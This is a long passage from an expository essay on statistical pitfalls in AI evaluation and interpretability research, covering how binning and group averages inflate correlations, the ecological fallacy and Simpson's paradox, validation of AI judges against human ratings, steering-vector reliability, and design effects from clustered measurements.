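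The plot doesn't show how weakly x predicts y for single items. Knowing x reduces the standard deviation of the error in predicting y only from 1 to 0.995. For two items picked at random, the one with the higher x also has the higher y 53% of the time. If one item comes from the top bin and the other from the bottom bin, this rises only to 60%, though a reader who sees ten points close to a rising line might expect nearly 100%.

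The axes add to this impression. The bin averages of y run from about −0.18 to 0.18, while the individual items run from about −4 to 4. Plotting software fits the axis to the plotted points, so the binned trend fills the frame. On an axis wide enough to show the individual items, the same ten points would look almost flat.

### The number and edges of the bins

The 0.95 depends on the choice of ten bins. Other choices give very different correlations for the same 10,000 items.

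| Bins | Items per bin | Share of x's variance between bins | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 100 | more than 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 10 | more than 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

Going from 20 bins to five loses some of the variance in x but removes more of the noise in y, so r rises. With two bins, r would always be exactly 1 or −1, because a straight line passes through any two points.

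The correlation also depends on where the bin edges fall. Suppose the researcher uses ten bins of equal width, from −4 to 4, instead of ten with equal counts. The two middle bins then hold almost 2,900 items each, and the two outermost hold about seven each. An average of seven items is so noisy that the expected correlation drops to about 0.8. If the researcher then leaves out bins with fewer than ten items, which sounds like good practice, the expected correlation returns to about 0.94. Readers can't tell from the final figure which of these rules the researcher chose, or when.

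Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Statistics about places can change when the boundaries are redrawn. In the best-known demonstration, Openshaw and Taylor (1979) used the 99 counties of Iowa, where the correlation between the Republican share of the vote and the share of elderly residents was 0.35. They merged the counties into larger zones in many different ways and got correlations ranging from strongly negative to almost perfectly positive.

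If someone assigns the counties at random to six groups of about equal size, the group averages behave much like a random sample of six points from a population with a correlation of 0.35. By Fisher's formula, about 95% of such groupings should have correlations between −0.65 and 0.90.

Real zones consist of neighbouring places, which tend to resemble each other. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, a thesis chapter, examines the effect of such zones using artificial maps of 400 regions. A program merged the regions at random into fewer and fewer zones, 1,000 times at each level. When the two variables were equally clustered in space, the average correlation stayed close to its original value, but the range of possible values generally widened as the number of zones fell. When the clustering differed and the original correlation was 0.4, the correlation tended strongly to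 rise for most pairs of variables. The chapter also cites a 1930s case from Gehlke and Biehl, in which a correlation strengthened steadily from −0.50 to −0.76 as the areas grew.

Binning data sorted on x pushes the correlation towards 1 or −1 whenever there is any linear trend and each bin is large enough. With arbitrary groups, the correlation may be about right on average but vary widely from one grouping to another, so the risk is that researchers choose a grouping after seeing the results. The categories in a set of prompts are closer to arbitrary groups, like Iowa's zones. The team could have split medicine into diagnosis and treatment, or combined history and geography, and either choice would have produced a different correlation.

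Economists often use binned plots, and *On Binscatter* (Cattaneo, Crump, Farrell and Feng, 2024) explains how to construct them. It treats the plot as an estimate of the average of y at each value of x. Wide bins blur the shape of that curve and narrow ones make it noisy, so the paper derives the number of bins that best balances the two errors. It also provides confidence bands and corrects a common mistake in adjusting for other variables. These methods improve the estimate of the average trend, but the correlation among the dots still doesn't measure how well x predicts a single y.

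Expected calibration error, a standard measure in AI evaluation, also depends on the bins. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. To calculate the error, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

Suppose a model assigns 60% confidence to 100 answers and 80% to another 100, and gets 70 right in each set. If each set has its own bin, confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points in both, so the calibration error is 0.10. If all 200 answers share one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, and the error is zero. Merging bins can lower the measured error, because overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another, but it can never raise it. Very small bins exaggerate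 the error. For a perfectly calibrated model with 70% confidence in every answer, chance alone gives an expected error of 0.11 with bins of ten answers and about 0.01 with bins of 1,000.

Binning does not always produce a smooth trend. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) asked whether the parts of a model that people can interpret are also the parts that matter most for its output. They scored features, which are patterns of activation that an auxiliary network learns to pick out, by how well a short description predicted where each one was active. They sorted the features into bins by score, disabled one bin at a time, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text.

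Almost every bin had nearly the same effect, and only two bins with very high scores stood out. A correlation across the bins would depend mainly on those two, and could make something that happens only at one extreme look like a general trend. Quirke and colleagues instead reported no relationship across most of the range and a positive one at the top. They also set the bin edges so that the features in each bin were active about equally often in total, which stops a bin from having a larger effect simply because its features are active more often. They disabled the features a bin at a time, so there are no single-feature effects to compare with the binned result.

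### AI judges on single responses and on averages

Many evaluations now use a language model as a judge to grade the output of other models. Researchers validate a judge by comparing its grades with human ratings, either response by response or after averaging over each model's responses.

Contreras did both. Three AI judges and the human raters scored the same 300 responses, about 12 from each of the 25 models.

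| Trait | Single responses, r | Model averages, r |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Deference | 0.14 | 0.38 |

These two traits had the highest and lowest correlations at both levels. For the other three, the correlations between model averages were 0.62 for responsiveness, 0.57 for boldness and 0.53 for verbosity. A user who wants to rank models by guardedness can put some trust in the judges. The judges are almost useless for deciding whether a particular response is deferential, since an r of 0.14 corresponds to 2% of the variance.

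Even these figures may overstate how closely the judges agree with people. The 300 responses were chosen partly by judge score, so that low, middling and high scores were all well represented, and a wider range of scores tends to raise a correlation. When Contreras used judge averages from all 2,500 responses but kept the human averages from the 300, the correlation for guardedness fell from 0.78 to 0.63. Part of that drop may have occurred because the people and the judges were no longer scoring the same responses. When both scored the same 12 responses from each model, a model that happened to give unusually guarded ones had both its averages shifted in the same direction, which raised the correlation.

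Averaging removes only errors that differ from one response to the next. If a judge rates every long response too high, the average over a thousand long responses will be too high by the same amount. Across the 25 models, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the average number of words per response, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings.

Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a much higher correlation in *FindLink*, a study of systems that answer questions about cancer research. Three human reviewers and an AI judge scored 12 systems' answers to the same 24 questions on a scale from 0 to 5. Across the 12 systems, the correlation between the average human score and the average AI score was 0.958, with a 95% interval from 0.854 to 0.989.

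The reviewers gave one of the systems, Hunyuan-7B, an average score of 3.48, while the judge gave it an average of 2.25. The reviewers ranked it fifth of the 12 and gave Gemini 3.5 Flash an average of 2.30. The judge scored the two systems the same, so a developer relying on it would have seen no reason to prefer either. Yet this disagreement barely affects the correlation, which would be 0.98 without Hunyuan-7B.

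The correlation stays high despite such a miss because the systems differ so much. Three of them received average scores of about 1 or less from both the reviewers and the judge, and almost any sensible grader would have put them at the bottom. Without those three, the published averages give a correlation of 0.83 among the remaining nine systems, with a Fisher interval from 0.38 to 0.96. This correlation is more relevant to a user choosing between competent systems.

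Twenty-four questions is also a small sample for measuring a system. The judge's average for Gemini 3.5 Flash was 2.25 on those 24 questions but 2.93 on a set of 120. The reviewers scored the same 24 answers as the judge, so a hard set of questions would lower their average and the judge's together and leave the correlation high. The 0.958 correlation therefore describes how well the judge reproduces human scores on a fixed set of questions, and does not show that those scores would be similar on other questions.

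Wei and colleagues present the correlation as a check on the judge at the level of whole systems, and warn that it does not make the judge interchangeable with people on single items. Their 12 systems and 24 questions give 288 pairs of scores, so they could have measured agreement on single items, but they report no correlation across the pairs. They do report that the judge's average for a system differed from the human average by 0.35 points on average, and that three-quarters of these differences were within half a point. These figures are more informative than r for anyone who intends to use the scores themselves.

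A correlation cannot reveal a constant difference between two sets of scores. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports the mean absolute error of its AI judge as well as correlations, because a judge that is always too strict by the same amount can have a high r even if its scores are far from the human scores. It also checks agreement on whether an answer passes or fails, which a high correlation does not guarantee. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an AI judge had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with human experts on one of the qualities it rated, but its average on the five-point scale was 3.50 and the experts' was 4.59.

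The human scores in such a comparison can also be averaged. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* compared its judge with the average of 16 experts, and the experts with each other in all 120 possible pairs. The judge's correlation with the average was substantially higher than the typical correlation between two experts. The paper took this to mean that the judge was more consistent with expert opinion than individual experts were with one another.

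Spearman's formula shows why this comparison favours the judge. Suppose that a single expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.4 and that all the experts measure the same thing. Any two experts' ratings will then have a correlation of 0.40. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 16 experts' ratings has a reliability of 0.91. A judge as noisy as one expert would have a correlation of √(0.4 × 0.91), or 0.60, with that average, so it would appear to beat the experts by 0.20 without being any better. The fair comparison is to correlate each expert's ratings with the average of the other 15, which also gives 0.60.

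He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied a comparison of this kind to AI judges of software engineering work. Their three datasets contain summaries of code, descriptions of changes to code, and ratings of how readable code is, with between three and nine human raters per item. Instead of a correlation, they used Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient of agreement that also penalises differences in level. They split the apparent gap between people and judge exactly into two parts:

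raw gap = (held-out human − judge) + (human pairs − held-out human)

Each term is an agreement score. The judge and the held-out human are each compared with the median of a panel, and the two humans in each pair are compared with each other. The first bracket is the fair comparison, and the second is the effect of pooling the ratings. In the example of the 16 experts, the correlations can be split in the same way, and nearly all of the judge's apparent lead of 0.20 is in the second bracket.

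On all three datasets, the best judge from the original study scored below the held-out human overall. The judges had looked strongest on the items that people disputed most. The fair comparison reduced GPT-4's apparent advantage in rating how well disputed descriptions of code changes explained the reason for the change. For disputed code summaries, He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place, and that rater showed the same kind of advantage over the others. Items counted as disputed because the other raters had disagreed about them, which lowers those raters' scores but doesn't affect the score of the rater in the judge's place.

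Pooling more raters also doesn't show which raters to use. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts and from 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers. Random error among the crowdworkers cannot explain the difference, because both panels' averages were reliable. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, and using a judge 64 times larger did not close the gap.

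Spearman's correction would not have revealed a problem with either panel, because it adjusts for reliability, which is how consistently a group of raters would give the same averages again. Two groups can each be consistent while rating different things. A correlation between a judge and "human ratings" should therefore be reported with the name of the panel and the number of ratings behind each average.

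## Why a pattern among group averages may not hold for single cases

Reducing noise brings points closer to a line without moving the line. In the binning example, the slope was about the same for single items and bin averages. But groups such as subjects, languages and datasets differ in more ways than the variable on the horizontal axis, so a line through their averages can be steeper than the line through the items in any one group, or slope the other way.

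### The ecological fallacy and Simpson's paradox

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages. An article by Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, quoted in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), credits the name to Selvin in 1958. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the idea to at least a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike.

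Across the uncertainty probe team's five subjects, the average hedging rating rises by 2.5 points for each unit of average probe score. Within each subject, however, the two measures are unrelated, so the expected difference in hedging between a medical answer with a score of 5 and one with a score of 4 is zero. The team could easily predict a difference of 2.5 points by applying the pattern among averages to single answers. More responses would make the subject averages more precise but would not correct this error.

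Two of the biases that Webster (2007) examines in *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* can make the slope among group averages differ from the slope among single cases. In confounding by group, the outcome has a different starting level in each group. For example, legal answers may include hedges by convention, regardless of the model's confidence. In effect modification by group, the effect of x varies between groups, as it would if the probe tracked hedging in history but not in arithmetic.

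Kurz calls the ecological fallacy a close relative of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship has one direction within every group and the opposite direction when the groups are pooled. The ecological fallacy is drawing a conclusion about individual items from group averages, whereas Simpson's paradox involves comparisons between items and requires no averages. A dataset can be misleading in either way or both, and one formula covers all these cases.

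### Splitting the item-level correlation

An item's distance from the overall mean has two parts: the distance from the item to its group's average, and the distance from that average to the overall mean. For x,

x − x̄ = (x − x̄_group) + (x̄_group − x̄)

and the same holds for y. Multiplying the two expressions and averaging over all items gives the covariance. The cross terms disappear, because the deviations within a group add up to zero. What remains is the covariance between the group averages plus the covariance within groups.

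Let η_X² (eta squared) be the share of the variance in x that lies between groups. If x has standard deviation σ_X, the group averages have standard deviation η_X σ_X and the deviations within groups have √(1 − η_X²) σ_X. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, so dividing everything by σ_X σ_Y gives

r = η_X η_Y r_group + √[(1 − η_X²)(1 − η_Y²)] r_within

This equation is exact if each group is weighted by its size. Robinson published the same equation in 1950, rearranged to give the group-level correlation.

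For the team's data, η_X² is 0.33 and η_Y² is 0.032, so r = 0.103 × 0.97 + 0.803 × 0, or 0.10. If the within-subject correlation were −0.1 instead of 0, the item-level correlation would be 0.02. This would be Simpson's paradox, because the relationship would be negative in every subject but slightly positive overall. At −0.2, the item-level correlation would be −0.06 and there would be no paradox, but the 0.97 correlation among the averages would be even more misleading.

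A perfect group-level correlation can coexist with almost no relationship among items. Suppose that 4% of the variance in each measure lies between groups, that the group averages fall exactly on a rising line, and that the measures are unrelated within groups. Both etas are 0.2, so

r = 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.96 × 0 = 0.04.

If both measures are roughly normal, the item with the higher x in a random pair will also have the higher y about 51% of the time.

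The item-level correlation can also be negative. *Regression in Voting Research*, a page of course notes, describes three communities in which 25%, 50% and 75% of voters earn over $50,000 and the same percentages vote Republican. The correlation across the communities is 1. If each community has 100 voters, the following split gives a correlation of −0.33 across the 300 voters.

| Community | High earners, Republican | High earners, other | Lower earners, Republican | Lower earners, other |
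|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| B | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

One-sixth of the variance in each measure lies between communities. The correlation is 1 between community averages and −0.6 within communities, so the correlation across individuals is 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × (−0.6) = −0.33. Only a third of the high earners vote Republican, compared with two-thirds of everyone else.

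An item-level correlation near zero can hide two strong relationships that nearly cancel. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, which criticises a study of infant mortality for relying on county averages, illustrates the problem with 16 invented individuals in four groups. The correlation is 0.998 between the group averages and −0.072 between the individuals, and the article concludes that the two variables do not correlate at the individual level. Within the four groups, however, the correlations range from −0.87 to −0.98. The individual-level correlation of −0.07 is the sum of +0.41 from differences between the groups and −0.48 from differences within them.

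### Robinson's census data

Robinson used the 1930 US census, which covered 97 million people aged ten and over. It recorded 16.3% of black people and 2.7% of white people as illiterate. He correlated race with illiteracy across individuals, then correlated the percentage of black residents with the percentage of illiterate residents across areas. He did the same for birthplace. In the census, 9.9% of people born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States.

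| Correlation with illiteracy | Persons | 48 states | Nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

For race, the correlation among state averages has the same sign as the correlation among individuals but differs in size, while for birthplace even the sign is different. Immigrants were more often illiterate than other Americans, but they were concentrated in states where illiteracy was low. Since the correlation among individuals was positive despite the negative contribution from state averages, the correlation within states must have been positive.

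The group-level correlations in both rows also become more extreme when states are merged into divisions. According to Robinson, merging has two opposite effects. Larger areas contain more varied people, which strengthens the correlation within areas and so lowers the group-level correlation. Larger areas also differ less from one another, which lowers the etas and so raises the group-level correlation. The second effect is usually larger.

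Robinson listed several well-known studies that had used area correlations because they lacked data on individuals, and concluded that the substitution was never safe. He showed that, for a positive relationship, the group-level correlation exceeds the item-level one whenever the within-group correlation is no larger than the item-level one. He considered this the normal case and wrote that all the evidence supported it, but Bakdash and Marusich's invented data are an exception.

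### What averages alone can establish

Statisticians soon looked for ways to recover individual relationships from group averages. The two best-known methods date from 1953. Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis calculated limits on the individual relationship, and Leo Goodman estimated it with a regression. The example of the three communities of voters shows what each method can determine.

Duncan and Davis's method uses only arithmetic. If a share x of a community earns over $50,000 and a share y votes Republican, the share that does both is at most the smaller of x and y. It is at least x + y − 1, or zero if that is negative. Community A therefore has between 0 and 25 high-earning Republicans, B between 0 and 50, and C between 50 and 75. In total, between 50 and 150 of the 150 high earners vote Republican, or 33% to 100%. This range is wide, but the method assumes only that the percentages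 are correct.

Goodman's regression gives a single answer. Let p be the Republican share among high earners and q the share among everyone else. In each community,

y = px + q(1 − x) = q + (p − q)x,

so a line fitted to the communities has intercept q and slope p − q. Here the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, which would mean that every high earner votes Republican and nobody else does. The method assumes that p and q do not rise or fall with the share of high earners. In the table above, p is 0% in A and B and 67% in C, and q rises from 33% to 100%.

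*Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* points out that if p and q were the same everywhere, the points would lie exactly on a line and R² would be 1. But R² can also be 1 when p and q vary enormously, as they do in the three communities, so a perfect fit is no evidence that Goodman's assumption holds.

*Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods with the neighbourhood model, which makes the opposite assumption that people in the same community behave alike whichever group they belong to. Under this model, all differences between groups come from where people live.

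| Method | High earners voting Republican | Others voting Republican | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duncan and Davis | 33% to 100% | 0% to 67% | None beyond correct percentages |
| Goodman | 100% | 0% | A group's rate does not depend on who else lives there |
| Neighbourhood model | 58% | 42% | Neighbours vote alike |
| Actual figures in the example | 33% | 67% | |

Elzayn and colleagues prove that the neighbourhood model's estimate of the difference between the groups is always η_X² times Goodman's. In the example, η_X² is one-sixth and Goodman's estimate is 100 percentage points, so the neighbourhood model's estimate is about 17. They replace the two exact assumptions with a weaker one about direction. If high earners vote more Republican than their neighbours, and both groups vote more Republican in richer communities, the true difference lies between 17 and 100 points. In the invented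 communities, high earners vote less Republican than their neighbours, so this assumption fails too.

The assumption about direction is more believable in the case that Elzayn and colleagues study, Covid-19 vaccination by political party. They expected local policies and norms to reinforce any difference between the parties, and they checked the direction with health records for about a million people. The records did not represent the whole population, but they were enough to support the assumption. From county averages, they estimated that 61% to 81% of Democrats and 33% to 56% of Republicans were vaccinated. Their range for the difference was about 67% narrower than Duncan and Davis's, and it excluded zero.

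Averages alone cannot confirm such assumptions. *Ignoramus Ignorabimus On Uncertainty in Ecological Inference* (2008) states that no statistical test can check them and tries to limit the possible error instead. A false assumption sometimes produces impossible estimates. For example, if communities A and C had voted 20% and 80% Republican, Goodman's line would have put Republican support at 110% among high earners and −10% among the rest. Shively (1969), in *"Ecological" Inference*, suspected that such estimates were common because the assumption was often false.

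Interpretability researchers rarely need these methods for their own data, since they have to measure single items before they can average them, but readers of a paper that gives only averages may need them. Suppose a monitor flags 10%, 20% and 30% of the responses in three categories of prompt, and reviewers judge 10%, 20% and 30% of the responses harmful. The correlation across categories is 1, but Duncan and Davis's limits show that the monitor may have flagged every harmful response or none of them. If both rates were 90%, the monitor must have flagged at least 89% of the harmful responses. The limits are therefore least helpful for rare failures, where a monitor matters most.

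### Steering across datasets and across prompts

In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) directly compared group averages with single cases. He used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude, such as willingness to accept changes to one's goals. For each set, he built seven steering vectors for Llama 2-7B-Chat from seven styles of prompt. Some prompts included an instruction, some included five worked examples, and some already contained the answer. He then steered the model with each vector and measured the change in its preference for the answer that showed the behaviour, where preference is that answer's score minus the other answer's score.

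Braun then checked whether vectors from different prompt styles succeeded on the same datasets and the same questions. They did tend to succeed on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 across the 36 datasets for many pairs of styles. The correlations across single questions were much more mixed, and the vectors built from five worked examples correlated negatively with many of the others.

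The dataset-level result suggests that behaviours which are hard to steer with one kind of vector tend to be hard to steer with another. A developer cannot use it to predict which questions a vector will work on, or whether a second vector would work on the same ones. More data would not make the question-level results agree with the dataset-level result, because the model's answer scores involve no random sampling, although some differences between questions may reflect accidents of wording.

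Averages also hid cases where steering moved the model the wrong way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that all seven styles moved the model in the intended direction on average over the 36 datasets, but that the model moved the wrong way on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets, and at 50% steering is as likely to harm as to help on any given question. These counts ignore the size of the shift, so a shift too small to change the model's answer counts as much as a large one.

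*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) had already examined 40 datasets with Llama 2 and a Qwen model, and found several in which steering moved almost half the questions the wrong way. In some datasets the questions formed two clusters, one of which could respond negatively. Part of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, although the vectors were built from data with balanced labels. Both models are now old, so the exact proportions may not apply to current ones.

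### Smooth averages of sudden changes

For each dataset, Tan and colleagues averaged the model's answer preference across questions at each of seven steering strengths, then fitted a line to the seven averages. A straight, rising line through these averages may not describe any single question. For example, if 70% of questions gain one point per unit of strength and 30% lose one, the average rises by 0.4 points per unit along a perfect line, even though no question gains 0.4.

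The same thing happens when each case changes abruptly. Suppose a model refuses each of 1,000 prompts until the steering strength passes that prompt's threshold, and then complies. The thresholds are normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 2.

| Steering strength | Prompts answered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 7 | 84% |
| 9 | 98% |

The five averages form a smooth S-shaped curve with ρ = 1 and r = 0.99, but every prompt behind them has a single jump from refusal to compliance. The curve shows how the thresholds for these jumps are distributed across prompts, not a gradual weakening of refusal within each prompt. Plotting a few dozen prompts separately would show the jumps.

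### Pooling fifteen languages

Pooling data can mislead even when no one plots averages. In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, Ogunade (2026) looked for a low-compute way to tell which inputs a small model should pass to a larger one. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, with 600 test examples in each of 15 African languages. Ogunade calculated Spearman correlations between several statistics of the models' hidden states and the gain in the probability of the right answer when the larger model took over. Ogunade adjusted them for the small model's confidence, the length of the text and how it was split.

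| Statistic | Variance between languages | Pooled correlation | Within languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular dispersion, layer 8 | 76% | +0.296 | +0.061 |
| Effective rank, layer 12 | 4% | −0.009 | −0.127 |

Angular dispersion measures how widely the directions of a text's token vectors spread. Three-quarters of its variance lay between languages, so it mostly indicated which language a text was in, and some languages benefited more from the larger model than others. Effective rank measures how many dimensions the token vectors fill. Its pooled correlation was nearly zero, but its relationship within languages was stronger than angular dispersion's, so a researcher who screened the two measures by pooled correlation would keep the wrong one. Effective rank is also an exception to Robinson's rule that relationships are no stronger within groups than overall.

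These figures are adjusted rank correlations, so the decomposition can check them only roughly. About 13% of the variance in the gain lay between languages. The published numbers for angular dispersion would be consistent with a correlation of nearly 0.9 among the 15 language averages. The numbers for effective rank do not fit the decomposition. So little of the variance in effective rank lay between languages that pooling could shift the correlation by only about 0.07, which is too little to turn −0.127 into −0.009. Some of that change may come from the adjustments, which Ogunade fitted separately in each language to get the within-language figure.

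The association between effective rank and whether the larger model turned a wrong answer into a right one changed sign, from +0.050 when languages were pooled to −0.027 within languages. The within-language figure was not significant after correction for the number of statistics tested, so it is better evidence that the relationship disappeared than that it reversed.

Ogunade recommends reporting η² next to any correlation pooled across languages. He tested whether a statistic's η² predicts how badly pooling distorts its correlation. Across 27 statistics the correlation was 0.42, but its interval included zero and nearly all of the effect came from one of the three models. The formula suggests a reason, since the distortion also depends on the η² of the outcome and the correlation between the group averages. A statistic that differs greatly between languages does no harm if those differences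 are unrelated to the outcome. A high η² is therefore a reason to compute the within-group correlation but cannot replace it.

The within-language correlation of −0.127 was also too weak to be useful for single inputs, even though its corrected p-value was below 10⁻³¹. None of the signals Ogunade tested made it worthwhile to choose between the models input by input. Using the larger model for everything was always more accurate.

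Languages are an obvious grouping, but others are easier to overlook, such as the categories of activities in Sofroniew and colleagues' study of emotion vectors. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the angles between a model's representations of concepts to try to predict which pairs it would fail to combine. The representations clustered by prompt type and task, and these clusters largely determined the angles. Subtracting each cluster's average from its members improved the predictions. The same step, applied to individual values instead of vectors, turns an item-level correlation into a within-group one.

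### When condition averages are enough

Robinson's paper led many researchers to distrust group averages altogether, which was also a mistake. In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the 1930 census with a model that included both individuals and states. They found that differences in racial make-up and birthplace could not explain the large differences in illiteracy between states. The relationship between illiteracy and a person's race or birthplace was considerably weaker once the model accounted for differences between states. They also found that illiteracy was strongly related to state laws that segregated schools, most of all among black people.

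They accepted Robinson's arithmetic, which Subramanian called "flawless", according to Harvard Medical School, but disputed the conclusion that only individual data matter. The opposite error, which they call the individualistic fallacy, is to explain outcomes by the traits of individuals while ignoring the setting they share. For example, a segregation law applies to a whole state, so measurements of individual residents would not reveal its effect without a comparison between states.

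In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace won a higher share of the vote in regions with more black residents, although surveys found that black voters were less likely to support him. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh, whose commentary Harvard Medical School quotes, concluded that other voters must have been more likely to choose Wallace when they lived in those regions. It would have been a mistake to infer black voters' preferences from the regional correlation, although it did provide information about their neighbours.

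Steering strength resembles a law in this respect, because every response in a condition receives the same strength. All its variance lies between conditions, so η_X is 1, the second part of the formula vanishes, and

r = η_Y r_group.

In the earlier example with five steering strengths, the item-level correlation is 0.18 × 0.97, or 0.17. It is smaller than the group-level correlation but cannot have the opposite sign. The average at each strength and its precision are the right results to report to a developer choosing a strength for a service with many users. But anyone promising that steering will help with each user's question needs the results for single questions.

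The team's correlation of 0.97 likewise supports the claim that subjects with higher average probe scores get more heavily hedged answers, at least among these five subjects. Whether the probe can serve as a monitor depends on which questions it receives. If it received equal numbers of questions from all five subjects, its scores would correlate with hedging at 0.10, the item-level figure. In a hospital that sent it only medical questions, the correlation would be 0, the within-subject figure.

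## Repeated measurements and selected results counted as independent evidence

If five points are too few, the team might go back to its 100,000 token scores, give each token its response's hedging rating, and calculate the p-value with n = 100,000. A correlation of 0.01 would then be significant, with p = 0.0016. But the 100 tokens in each response come from one answer to one prompt and share the same rating. Counting such related measurements as independent observations is a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication.

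### The design effect

The earlier rule that an average of m measurements has variance σ²/m applies only if the measurements are independent. Related measurements tend to deviate in the same direction, so less of their noise cancels. Suppose that any two measurements from the same group have a correlation of ICC, short for intraclass correlation. Their sum then contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ICC × σ². Dividing by m² gives

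variance of the average = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. The ICC is also the share of total variance that lies between groups, so it is close to η² when groups are large. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the design effect to Kish's 1965 work on surveys and adds that the average group size is a reasonable substitute for m when groups differ in size.

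The effective sample size is the number of independent measurements that would give an equally precise estimate. It equals the number of measurements divided by the design effect. For 1,000 responses of 100 tokens each, the formula gives the following.

| ICC within a response | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error too small by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 | 1 |
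| 0.01 | 1.99 | 50,251 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 9,174 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 1,980 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

For a correlation, the product of the two measures' ICCs replaces the single ICC. The copied ratings are identical within a response, so their ICC is 1. The product therefore equals the ICC of the probe scores, and the table applies with that value.

Suppose that this ICC is 0.5 and the probe's scores are unrelated to hedging. The token-level correlation then varies by chance with a standard error of 0.022, but the software calculates 0.003. About 78% of such studies would report a significant correlation at the 5% level. A chance correlation of 0.045, two true standard errors from zero, would get a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵. If the team averaged the tokens in each response first, the same data would give r = 0.063 with n = 1,000 and the correct p-value of 0.05.

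The responses are also grouped, with 200 in each subject. The η² values are 0.33 for the probe scores and 0.032 for the ratings, so the design effect for the item-level correlation is 1 + 199 × 0.33 × 0.032, or about 3.1. The 1,000 responses therefore provide about as much information as 320 independent ones, though this estimate is rough because there are only five subjects.

### Design effects in published evaluations

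In some evaluations, correlated answers make the effective sample much smaller than the total number of answers. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The intraclass correlation (ICC) within prompts was 0.258, giving a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each maintenance rule. A model that got one question about a rule right usually got the others right too. The average ICC was 0.896, which reduced the effective sample to about 130. For a model with 75% accuracy, the margin of error grew from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. In the four closest comparisons among the top models, no difference was significant once each rule counted as one observation.

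Asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for evaluations of this kind. For every pair of questions in the same group, the method multiplies the two scores' deviations from the overall average. It then sums the products, divides by n², and adds the result to the usual squared standard error. Pairs that succeed or fail together increase the total. The method does not require groups of equal size or a single ICC. Miller applied it to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column below is calculated from the ratio of the two standard errors.

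| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

RACE-H has far fewer questions than DROP, but its score is more precise. So neither the number of questions nor the fact that they come in groups reliably indicates how precise a score is.

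Grouping can also make a comparison more precise. When two models answer the same prompts, a hard prompt lowers both scores, and its effect cancels out of the difference. *Who Gets Named* points out that widening the interval by the design effect would then be wrong, because the interval should be narrower. Miller recommends analysing the difference between the two models' scores on each prompt. If their scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference.

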